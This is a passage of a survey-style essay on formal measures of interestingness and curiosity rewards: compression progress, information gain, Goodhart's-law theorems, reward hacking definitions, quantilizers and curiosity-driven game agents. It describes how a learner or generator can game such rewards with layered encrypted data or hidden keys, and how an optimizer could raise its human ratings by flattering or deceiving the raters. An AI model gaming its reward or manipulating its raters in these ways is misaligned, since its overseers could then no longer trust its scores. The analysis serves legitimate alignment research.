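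No other data of the same size could produce a noticeably larger reward. If the learner stores whatever it can't compress in its original form, encoding an observation on arrival never takes many more bits than the observation itself contains. The total reward therefore can't exceed the amount of data received by more than a little, and a gigabyte of encrypted zeros comes within a few hundred bits of that limit. A gigabyte of English prose produces a much smaller reward, because even the best compressors need about a billion bits for it. The reward is smaller still if the learner already knew English, since encoding the text on arrival would then have taken fewer than the full eight billion bits.

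People can enjoy a stream of puzzling details that is explained at the end, as in a detective story, and Schmidhuber explains jokes in much the same way. The device might even be a good joke the first time. But a reader who saw the same trick 37,500 times in a row would stop laughing long before the end, whereas the formula gives the full reward every time. The reader also recovers the same gigabyte of zeros each time.

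*Driven by Compression Progress* is more cautious than the goal Yudkowsky attributes to the talk. It assumes that curiosity helps an agent with limited resources find external rewards when these are rare, and it explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm, so it defends compression progress as one motive among several. But Schmidhuber's simplest suggestion for combining curiosity rewards with external ones is to add them, and a curiosity reward of eight billion bits a second would overwhelm most external rewards unless the designer capped it or gave it a very small weight.

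### Why the learner has to be limited

The attack works only on a learner with limited computing power. The shortest program for the encrypted gigabyte contains the cipher, the key and an instruction to encrypt zeros, and its length is the same before and after the device reveals the key. An ideal compressor that always found the shortest program would therefore compress the data no further after learning the key.

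But an ideal compressor would make no progress on any other data either. It would always have the shortest description of its history, so it could never improve, whether the data were encrypted zeros or observations explained by Newton's laws. Compression progress requires a learner that can miss regularities, and Schmidhuber assumes one whose compressor is weaker than Kolmogorov's ideal.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a similar example that Steve Rayhawk came up with in 2009. A pseudorandom generator stretches an n-bit seed into 2^n bits. The agent sees these bits first and the seed afterwards. The seed lets it replace the 2^n bits with a description of roughly n bits, and the saving grows without limit as n increases. Looks points out that the gain disappears if the agent ignores running time. Before seeing the seed, the agent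 could store a short stretch of the data along with an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces it. This program is about as short as one that contains the seed.

Schmidhuber also suggests a version of C that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the time counts the same as shortening the program by one bit. Looks calculates that knowing the seed then saves at most about log n bits. Trying every seed takes about n × 2^n steps, which is n times as long as printing the 2^n bits, and a factor of n in time adds log n bits. Knowing the 128-bit key to the encrypted gigabyte saves more time, because the gigabyte is far shorter than 2^128 bits. Searching for the key takes about 2^135 steps, which adds 135 bits, while decrypting with the known key takes perhaps 2^33 steps, which adds 33. Revealing the key therefore saves about 100 bits, which is still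 harmless.

No real learner could use this version to protect itself, because it would have to accept a program that it could not run to the end and trust that the program would eventually print the right gigabyte. Looks makes essentially this point, arguing that the principle is meant for agents with limited resources, which can't try all the seeds.

A better defense depends on what counts as a compressor. After the reveal, the history on which Schmidhuber tests both compressors includes the key. If a compressor is a program that reproduces one particular history, the old one contains the encrypted gigabyte bit by bit, and the reward is about 8 × 10^9. If it is instead a general procedure for compressing data that tries every key it finds on everything in storage, the old procedure would compress the history as tightly as the new one, and the reward would be zero. Such a learner would get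 a large reward from the first encrypted gigabyte, while it was learning to use keys, and no reward from the second.

The same change would also make textbooks boring. To a learner that can apply what it reads, a physics book would be like the key, since it contains a short description of data the learner already has. The old procedure would compress the data just as well with the book in its history, so the learner would get no reward for understanding it. A device could also get around the defense by hiding each key in a new kind of puzzle that the old procedure couldn't solve.

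Schmidhuber's 1997 system offers another defense. It had two opposing modules that proposed experiments and bet on the outcomes. When they disreed, the winner gained the reward that the loser lost, so their total reward stayed constant. A module with a key that the other lacked could win bets on encrypted data only until the other learned to refuse them. This limits the gains from encrypted data, but the total reward is the same whether the modules study physics or a string of zeros, so it can't measure how rich their world is.

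Looks's own repair is to weight the progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on books and faces counts and progress on pseudorandom sequences does not. The weights would have to apply either to the data as it arrives or to what the learner eventually finds in it. If they applied to the data as it arrives, an undeciphered script would be worthless until somebody deciphered it. If they applied to what the learner finds, the device could encrypt an album of portraits that the learner already had and then reveal the key. The learner would make enormous progress on images of faces but would gain only another copy of the album.

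### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an observation reduces an agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealized agents, defines it as

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e),

where w gives the agent's degree of belief in each hypothesis, e is the observation, and Ent is the entropy, or the average number of bits needed to specify the true hypothesis.

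If the agent is uncertain only about which of 2^128 equally likely keys the device has picked, the entropy is 128 bits before it learns the key and zero afterwards. The agent gains 128 bits, and the gigabyte of data adds nothing to that. An ideal agent could gain those bits before the key is revealed, by checking each key against the encrypted stream and ruling out the wrong ones. The reveal would then give it no new information.

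The agent's reward must depend on changes in its beliefs, not just on how improbable its observations are. A reward for improbability alone, −log ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent gave to the observation e, gives the agent one bit for every toss of a fair coin, however well it understands coins. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts an agent with this reward from finding out which environment it is in.

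*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that maximizes information gain. In the most general case, its hypotheses are all computable environments, including those with random elements, and simpler ones start with more weight. The paper proves that the agent does not count noise as information. The agent also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes.

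In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau gives a reason why knowledge may be unusually hard to fake. An agent can tamper with its surroundings to produce reward, but it can't plant new knowledge there, because it would already know whatever it planted. He suspects that no other non-trivial goal has this property.

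Yudkowsky's device avoids part of this argument by choosing its key at random where the agent can't see it, so the agent can build the device without knowing what it will learn from it. But the agent gains at most 128 bits for each key, so by this measure the device is a very poor source of knowledge. A learner rewarded for compression progress, by contrast, gains eight billion bits.

An agent that seeks information would still collect many pointless facts. Suppose someone filled a terabyte disk with coin tosses years ago. If the agent is certain that the disk's contents are fixed, reading it yields 8 × 10^12 bits of information. If the agent instead thinks that chance settles each bit as it reads, reading the disk tells it nothing about which hypothesis is true. If it gives a share f of its belief to hypotheses that each specify the contents, and the rest to the hypothesis of chance, its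 expected gain from reading N bits is exactly f × N. Even when f is one in a million, the agent expects to gain eight million bits from the disk, but only about 20 from learning which of a million equally likely theories of physics is true.

The same applies to the position of every pebble on a beach. Orseau and colleagues' agent prefers a fact that explains other things only when learning that fact reduces the agent's uncertainty more. It also has no reason to leave things intact if it would learn more by taking them apart.

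In practice, information gain also needs an estimator, because nobody can compute beliefs over all computable environments. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention that some researchers measure it by the change in a model's predictions of existing data. The encrypted gigabyte is a problem again on that measure. Before a limited learner sees the key, it gives each bit a probability of one half. Afterwards it can predict every bit with certainty, so it gains one bit of information for each bit of data, or 8 × 10^9 in all. The 128-bit limit applies only to an agent that could have found the key by itself.

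### Interest as expected progress

An agent choosing what to study needs to know which data will be worth the effort, but measures such as compression progress can show this only afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber tackled this problem in May 2026. *Position*, a conference version of the work by Schmidhuber and Herrmann, defines interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". The question is whether past progress on some data predicts further progress.

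This approach attaches an object to the learner's compressed history and examines how the shortest description of the two together shrinks as the learner uses more computation. Each sudden drop in length is a breakthrough. The object may be random, in which case nothing shrinks, or it may have regularities of its own. The most interesting case is an object that also helps explain the history, or that the history helps explain.

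They prove their theorems about two-part descriptions, in which larger models correspond to longer running times. Let t be the size in bits of the models that the learner has considered so far, m the size of the model that produced the last drop, and n the length of the string. If the string comes from a source that favors short strings or short programs, the probability of another drop is

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n)).

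The difference t − m is the stagnation length. Every ten extra bits of stagnation make another breakthrough about a thousand times less likely. The size and number of earlier drops hardly affect this likelihood, although many practical systems rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement. The formula is imprecise for short stagnation lengths, because the logarithmic term for a string of a million bits could be 20 bits or several times that.

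Expected progress depends on the prior, the assumption about where strings come from. Under the Length Prior, a random process generates the string directly. Under the Algorithmic Prior, it generates a program that prints the string. Suppose the learner's current description is 1,000 bits longer than the largest model it has considered. If the description gets shorter again, the average saving is about two bits under the Length Prior and about 500 under the Algorithmic Prior. Such a drop is also roughly 1,000 times more likely under the Algorithmic Prior, so the expected progress is about 250,000 times greater. Under the Speed Prior, which also penalizes slow programs, almost no further progress is expected.

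The theorems measure running time on the busy beaver scale, which is far beyond anything physical, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three simple systems for up to 100,000 steps. Each system can in principle perform any computation.

| System | How it works | Longest programs | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Reads the first symbol of a word, deletes the first two, and appends a string that depends on the symbol it read | Rules with 13 symbols in total | About 120 million |
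| Rule 110 | A ring of 512 cells, each of which changes according to its own state and its neighbors' | 25 starting cells | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which the tests used seven | 11 instructions | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs with different running times printed the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could track how the shortest known description of that output improved with time. They weighted the outputs by each of the three priors. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last improvement grew. The results under the Speed Prior were less pessimistic than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where hardly any program finishes quickly.

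These results are good evidence that recent progress is a sensible guide to objects that simple processes produce at random. They provide little evidence about encrypted data, because a serious cipher would not fit in 11 Brainfuck instructions.

### Layers of encryption

A forger can make data that lets a learner keep making breakthroughs in compression. The forger encrypts a gigabyte of zeros, puts another gigabyte of zeros in front of the result, and encrypts the whole thing under a new key. Repeating the last two steps until there are ten layers produces a ten-gigabyte file that looks like noise. A learner that removes the outer layer finds a gigabyte of zeros, which it can describe in a few bits, followed by nine gigabytes that still look like noise. Each further layer it removes saves another 8 × 10^9 bits.

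The device could reveal one key whenever the learner was about to lose interest, or it could leave the learner to find the keys. Suppose the outer key has only 40 unknown bits and each inner key has one more than the last. At a billion keys a second, trying every possible key takes about 18 minutes for the first layer and six and a half days for the tenth. Because the search time doubles from layer to layer, each breakthrough takes about as long as all the previous ones together. The next wait is never long relative to the time already spent, so a learner following a rule based on recent progress would carry on.

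The rule would also be correct to predict further compression progress, since progress occurs nine more times after the first layer. But the learner would have spent 13 days of computation on ten gigabytes of zeros.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorems allow for persistent progress of this kind. The two cite a result in algorithmic statistics that for every valid profile, meaning every permitted pattern of drops, some strings follow it closely. So for any number of drops, some string has a profile with that many in succession. On the busy beaver scale, no feasible process could make strings with late drops, or highly sophisticated strings, except by extraordinary luck. The layered file doesn't have late drops on that scale. A few thousand bits are enough for the cipher and all ten keys, so its ten drops merge into a single early one. Its long series of breakthroughs appears only on the scale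 of ordinary running time, but real learners work on that scale, and the file is easy to make there.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that strings that go on yielding progress after a long stagnation "are just rare under the priors we investigated." This is a reasonable answer for a learner that takes its data as it comes, because a random process would seldom produce such a string. But a forger can write the layered file deliberately, using a short program and a source of random keys.

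The layered file isn't especially improbable under the Algorithmic Prior, which gives a string a probability of roughly 2^−K, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The file's complexity is a few thousand bits. A typical novel's is probably hundreds of thousands, unless it has a much shorter description that nobody knows, so any particular novel is probably far less likely than the file.

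The protection that rarity provides matters most in the application Herrmann and Schmidhuber have in mind, a system that generates its own data, learns from it, and generates more, with no human filtering. The measure of interest would guide the generator, so the generator would be optimizing its data for that measure. As it learned what scored well, its output would stop resembling a sample from any of the three priors.

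Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that a mature system could also judge data by its content, using priors suited to each field. It might learn, for example, that further work on mathematical proofs tends to yield progress and further work on noisy recordings does not. That should help with natural data. But a system that learned from its own record of progress would find that work on layered files had yielded progress every time, and would come to favor them. They also speculate that for some things, such as living organisms and the weather, a long history of discoveries predicts further discoveries better than recent progress alone. A file with a thousand layers would have a longer and steadier history of progress than organisms or the weather.

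Orseau's argument about planted knowledge suggests a partial defense. The system could require the generator to pass on all its information about how it made the data, including any keys. Encrypted zeros would then compress to a few hundred bits from the start and earn no reward. But the generator could have a separate program choose the keys at random and store them where neither it nor the learner would access them until later, so it would have no keys to pass on. Rewarding the generator for the learner's progress would encourage this.

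## General theorems on maximizing a formula

Hash chains, random tables and encrypted streams each defeat particular measures, but some theorems apply to whole classes of formulas. The simplest one limits what can score highest under any short formula.

### The first top-scoring string

Let f be a formula that a computer can evaluate for every string of n bits. A program can go through all 2^n strings in alphabetical order, work out each score, and print the first string that gets the highest one. Besides f and n, the program needs only fixed instructions for the search, so the string x that it prints satisfies

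K(x) ≤ K(f) + K(n) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant.

Suppose f takes 5,000 bits to write down, and let x be the first million-bit string that maximizes it. Then x has a description of little more than 5,000 bits. Fewer than one in 2^990,000 strings of that length has a description that short. This holds even though nobody could search through 2^1,000,000 strings, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time. The first maximizer of a short computable formula is therefore never incompressible. It can't be highly sophisticated either, since a string's sophistication exceeds its Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant.

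Other strings may tie with x. Picking out one of N tied strings takes up to log N extra bits, so an incompressible string can share the top score only if an enormous number of others do too. For example, a formula could give the top score to every million-bit string with equal numbers of zeros and ones. There are about 2^999,990 of these, and nearly all of them look like noise, but the first is 500,000 zeros followed by 500,000 ones. If a 5,000-bit formula gives its top score to a novel whose Kolmogorov complexity is 200,000 bits, it must give the same score to roughly 2^195,000 other strings. Some of these may be good novels too, but the formula doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

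A real optimizer takes shortcuts instead of trying every string. If its method is deterministic and has a short program, its output has a short description for the same reason. If it starts from random bits, as many search methods do, it may end at an incompressible string.

### The pseudorandom Earth

Compressibility is a fault in x only if rich objects have to be incompressible. Bennett's example in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, an Earth whose accidents are pseudorandom, suggests that they don't. Everything on that Earth follows from the laws of physics, a starting state and the seed of the pseudorandom generator. Picking out one object by its position to the nearest cubic millimeter and a time to the nearest millisecond, anywhere in the planet over 4.5 billion years, takes about 170 more bits. If the laws and the starting state are simple, every book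 in that world has a description of perhaps a few thousand bits.

These books would probably be no worse than ours. No fast test can distinguish a strong generator's output from coin tosses. One such test is to run evolution on the output and check how interesting the results are. If they were reliably less interesting than with real chance, the generator would fail the test. The test simulates billions of years of physics, but a longer seed should let the generator pass it, if strong generators exist at all.

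A short formula can therefore have a rich maximizer, but the thought experiment gives no reason to expect one. Hash chains have descriptions about as short as those of the pseudorandom books, and nothing in the proof makes either more likely to be the maximizer.

### Estimators under optimization

The proof requires a computable formula, so it doesn't cover Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication. Incompressible strings do score highest on both. But an optimizer has to use a computable estimator in their place, and the proof applies to the estimator.

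Kolmogorov complexity is usually estimated by compressing a file with an ordinary program and measuring the result. Suppose the compression program is 100,000 bits long. No program can shrink every string, so some million-bit strings get an estimate of at least a million. By the proof, the first string with the highest estimate has a Kolmogorov complexity of little more than 100,000 bits. The estimate is nearly exact for a typical run of coin tosses, but it is about 900,000 bits too high for the string that the optimizer picks. For strings of ten million bits, the error grows to about 9.9 million.

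One can prove with exponential effort that a string is deep, so an estimator of logical depth could avoid such overestimates by assigning only as much depth as it had proved within some time limit. Its top-scoring string would then really be deep. But Bennett's diagonal string is also provably deep, so correcting the estimator's errors would not fix the fault in the measure itself.

The proof's limit on K(x) gets weaker as the formula gets longer. A scoring model learned from human judgments may have billions of parameters. For a million-bit text, the limit is then far above a million bits and rules nothing out.

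### Four ways for a measure to fail

Whether a maximizer is any good depends on how the formula differs from what people value. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a simple model of each of the four mechanisms behind the law. All four could affect logical depth:

- **Regressional.** The books with the highest estimated depth owe part of their rank to errors in the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.
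- **Extremal.** People fitted the measure to ordinary cases, and either the fit was too simple or the relationship changes beyond some point. Fossils and genomes lie on one side of that point and hash chains on the other.
- **Causal.** Appending 4,000 hash digests to a dull book makes it deep but no better.
- **Adversarial.** Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras. Authors paid by depth would buy hashing chips.

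This is a classification, with no conditions for when each failure occurs or how bad it gets. Several theorems supply such conditions.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the regressional case, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. Write the score as U = V + X, where V is an object's true richness and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that V and X are independent and consider an optimizer that accepts any object scoring above a threshold, then let the threshold rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the expected richness of the accepted objects returns to the average for all objects. If the tail of the error falls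 faster than any exponential and richness has no upper bound, the expected richness grows without limit.

For example, suppose richness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error follows either the same bell curve or a heavy-tailed one, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected richness, bell-curve error | Expected richness, heavy-tailed error |
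|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 10 is a worse sign than a score of 3, because it is more likely to come from a very large error than from great richness. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failures are the easiest to beat, since a judge can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Here the correct discount reverses the ranking, so a judge who knew the distributions of richness and error would choose the object that scored 3. But few judges would know the tail of the error distribution, because it depends on cases that hardly anyone has seen.

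For logical depth, the error almost certainly has a heavy tail. Suppose objects come from random programs and hashing has no shortcut. A program that runs 4,000 hash chains for 10^24 steps each is only a few bits longer than one that runs them for 10^12 steps, so it is only a few times less likely, but its output is a trillion times deeper. Nobody would call that output a trillion times richer, so nearly all of the extra depth is error.

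Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed score prevents this kind of failure. They also warn that capping a score can introduce new errors, for instance by teaching a stock-trading agent to ignore the largest gains and losses. Capping depth would also leave hash chains with the same score as the best books.

Independence is the assumption that fails most clearly, because a richness formula makes different errors about different kinds of object. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which richness again follows the standard bell curve. The score is exact for objects whose richness is above 1 or below −1. For those in between, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of richness, yet the expected richness levels off at 1 as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit. This happens because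 nearly all the top scorers are overrated objects from the unreliable range, mostly near its upper end. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which overlooks the clustering near the upper end.) Similarly, a formula that scored masterpieces and rubbish perfectly, but was unreliable about ordinary books, would give nearly all its highest scores to the better ordinary books rather than to masterpieces.

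Later work replaces independence with particular kinds of dependence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had shown that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower goals among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi then examined errors that depend on the goal. If goal and error jointly follow bell curves with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal above a threshold m grows roughly as

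m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), in which case the expected goal always rises with the score. Without that condition, the expected goal can fall as the score rises. For example, when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25.

Their other case resembles hash chains more closely, because the error tends to be large where the goal is small. The goal can be zero or more, and the error has a power-law tail with exponent k. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal falls toward zero in proportion to 1/m^(k−1). A lighter tail is worse here because the expected goal falls faster, as 1/m² when k = 3 and as 1/m³ when k = 4.

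### Attributes that a formula leaves out

Richness may consist of several qualities, and a formula may measure only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem with a robot that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the robot maximizes a formula that includes only some of them.

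In one of their examples, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. For a text, the four could be depth, variety, coherence and emotional force. Suppose a draft starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the formula rewards only depth and variety. As the optimizer shifts resources towards these two, the total can rise to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the formula reaches its maximum when depth and variety are each about 7.1, which leaves nothing for coherence or emotional force and brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

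Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give two conditions under which maximizing any incomplete formula eventually leads to arbitrarily low utility. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when returns diminish suitably in every attribute. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

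Competition for resources is a fair assumption for strings of fixed length, because every bit used for a story is unavailable for hash digests. But the loss is limited, since a text can't have less than no coherence, and the worst outcome is a worthless string. For a machine that rearranges the universe, like the supercontroller of the 2014 proposals, the omitted attributes could include people's well-being, which can fall far below zero.

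The model also suggests remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, each gain in a suitable formula is a real gain, but the robot then has to recognize attributes that nobody told it about. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the formula before the robot moves too far, each time covering the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing. If it might waste resources, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies, so that the robot trades only between the most and least valuable attributes and leaves the rest alone, leads to the best possible state when returns diminish. An editor could improve a manuscript this way by repeatedly asking for more of whatever it lacked most, but this would rely on the editor's judgment, which the formula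 was supposed to replace.

A formula can also go wrong by rewarding a means to a goal along with the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a reward M for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the formula also gives M/20 for each step at an intermediate stage, the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. With M at 1,000 and a wait of about 100 steps, reaching the goal repeatedly averages about 10 per step, while staying at the intermediate stage gives 50. Rewarding logical depth risks this mistake because long computations are usually a means to something else.

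### Formulas that never contradict the goal

The strictest requirement is that a formula never rank two options the opposite way from the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy increases the expected value of one and decreases that of the other. It proves that if an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same result holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

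The condition is harder to meet when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a dull book, a good book and a great book have a richness of 0, 1 and 10, and a formula scores them 0, 5 and 10, which puts them in the right order. Now compare the good book with a lottery that gives the great book 40% of the time and the dull one otherwise. The lottery's expected richness is 4, above the good book's 1, but its expected score is also 4, below the good book's 5. To avoid such reversals, the formula has to preserve the relative sizes of all the differences in richness as well as the order, which would make it richness itself on another scale.

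A deterministic machine that prints a string of fixed length has only finitely many options. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all lead to the same behavior, some informative formula never contradicts the goal, even though it doesn't rank everything exactly as the goal does. One example is a pass mark that gives 1 to every string above a certain richness and 0 to the rest. But nobody can write down this pass mark without a test for richness.

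Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Under it, a masterpiece with a low score counts against a formula as much as a worthless string with a high one, although an optimizer would be unlikely to find the masterpiece. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, under which a formula is hackable if maximizing it gives a worse result than some base policy, such as ordinary human practice. Logical depth fails even this test if hash digests are worth less than an average book. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a formula repaired by its method can pass, because the best policy under the repaired formula does at least as well as the base policy. For richness, this would mean the top-scoring object was no worse than a typical one.

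### Quantilizers

Another approach is to keep the imperfect formula and optimize it less. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted source. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Jessica Taylor's proof that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking from the source directly. The bound holds because a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to pick any given object.

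Suppose one in a million submissions to a magazine is a disguised hash chain that outscores every honest entry. The richness of the honest entries and the formula's error follow bell curves of the same width.

| Fraction kept | Average richness of honest picks (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of picking a hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
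| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a million | No honest entries left | Certain |

As selection tightens, the risk of a forgery grows in proportion, while richness grows slowly. For example, tightening the selection from 1% to 0.1% makes a forgery ten times as likely and adds about half a standard deviation of richness.

The limit on forgeries also applies to masterpieces. If the source produces a masterpiece once in a billion submissions, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% picks one at most once in ten million tries. It can't reliably produce anything its source rarely produces, so it loses much of what makes a powerful optimizer worth building.

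The bound's usefulness also depends on where the objects come from. If they come from random programs instead of human authors, hash chains are probably far more common than novels, because the programs that generate them are much shorter. An optimizer strong enough to find the novels would find hash chains long before.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when the source's typical actions are very good or very bad. Repetition can let the factor compound. If a machine writes a story by picking each sentence from the top 10%, a particular 100-sentence story can become up to 10^100 times as likely as it was under the source, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Ranking only complete stories avoids the compounding.

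Developers of language models often use a softer limit, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. With the t-distribution used above, about one object in 10^18 has an error greater than a million. Suppose an optimizer produces such an object once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 bits. Such objects have become about ten trillion times as likely, an increase that could not happen with a quantilizer. The KL divergence stays small because it is an average over all outputs, and these objects are still rare.

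Even a very crude formula can be worth using at the right optimization strength. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this Goldilocks' law in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that however little information about the goal a formula is allowed to contain, some formula within that limit improves on the best uninformed policy if the optimization is weak enough. The proof requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The theorem doesn't give the right strength, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

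### Whether an exact formula could be short

None of these results shows that every formula fails. The theorems about imperfect objectives all assume a gap between the formula and the goal, such as an error term or an omitted attribute. A formula that stated exactly what people value would have no such gap, and no object could be better than its maximizer, even if that maximizer were highly compressible.

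The dispute is over whether an exact statement could be short. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) and *Complex Value Systems* (2011) that it could not. In his view, evolution gave people many separate motives that no simple principle unites, and losing one of them could make the future worthless. For example, a machine with every human value except boredom might find the best experience and replay it forever. Adding a measure of richness might not fix this, because a machine that rewarded variety without requiring that anyone experience it could fill the universe with hash digests, no two of them alike. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine has to learn human values in detail from people.

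The failures of depth, epiplexity and compression progress fit his argument, but a handful of failures can't show that every short formula fails. Marklund and colleagues come closer to a proof. They show that a formula is safe for a highly capable agent only if it contains at least

(1/p) × [v log(v/ε) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the goal. Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and ε is slightly more than the value an agent would achieve by maximizing an irrelevant formula. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. If v is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula needs about four million bits. The number is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the formula has to cover a great many.

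The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This assumption is false for richness, since a good novel is still good with one comma changed. An extended version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the values of different groups must still be independent.

The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that only prints strings. A result is catastrophic in the theorem's sense only if it is worse than what an uninformed policy would achieve, and a string chosen without information is already worthless. The machine can also print any string with certainty, so p is 1 and there is no need to cover many outcomes. A designer could give the top score to one good novel and zero to everything else. That formula would be perfectly safe but useless, because the designer would already have the novel.

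The best reply to Yudkowsky is that a formula can point to human values without listing them. On the pseudorandom Earth, "simulate history up to this date, then work out what these people value" might specify their values exactly in a few thousand bits, even though those values seem endlessly complicated. But nobody could run the simulation, so an optimizer would again need an estimator. Yudkowsky's argument still supports the narrower claim that no short formula people could find and run would capture what they value.

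A more practical version scores an object by how highly well-informed living readers would rate it after long study. This takes one sentence to state and comes close to Yudkowsky's own advice to learn from people, but the optimizer could raise the ratings by flattering or deceiving the readers. Replacing the readers with a model of their judgments would keep the optimizer from influencing them, but the model would be a formula with billions of parameters and errors of its own.

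## Experiments with agents rewarded for curiosity or novelty

The theorems concern optimizers that push a formula to its limit. Researchers have also used formulas that measure interestingness to train real agents, which are much weaker optimizers, mostly in video games and small simulated worlds. These agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually favoring the ones that brought more reward. The formula replaces the game's own score as the reward or adds to it.

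### Prediction error and the random screen

The simplest formula rewards an agent for failing to predict what it sees next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. One network, φ, turns each screen image x into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Another network, f, predicts the features of the next image from the current one and the agent's action a. The reward is the squared error,

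r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖².

As f learns, familiar places stop paying and the agent has to go somewhere new.

The agents never saw the game's score during training, but with the better of two kinds of features they outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros. an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The agents also learned to stay alive, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked partly because designers lay out games so that a player who looks for new things makes progress. In a few games, such as Atlantis, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

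Curious agents were expected to get stuck on random noise, as Schmidhuber's first ones could have when shown a screen of it. This is now known as the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in the games, so they built a maze to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from a goal and earned a reward for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

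The better features came from a network trained to predict the agent's action from two successive images. Such features should leave out anything the agent can't affect, such as static on a screen. This precaution failed when the agent had the remote control, because it could then control the noise.

In a simpler world, an agent with this reward does get stuck. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same picture, while each cell in the other half shows a new random picture at every visit. The agent starts just inside the random half and takes 35,000 steps, with curiosity as its only reward. The table gives the final error of the agent's model on the predictable half, averaged over five runs.

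| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

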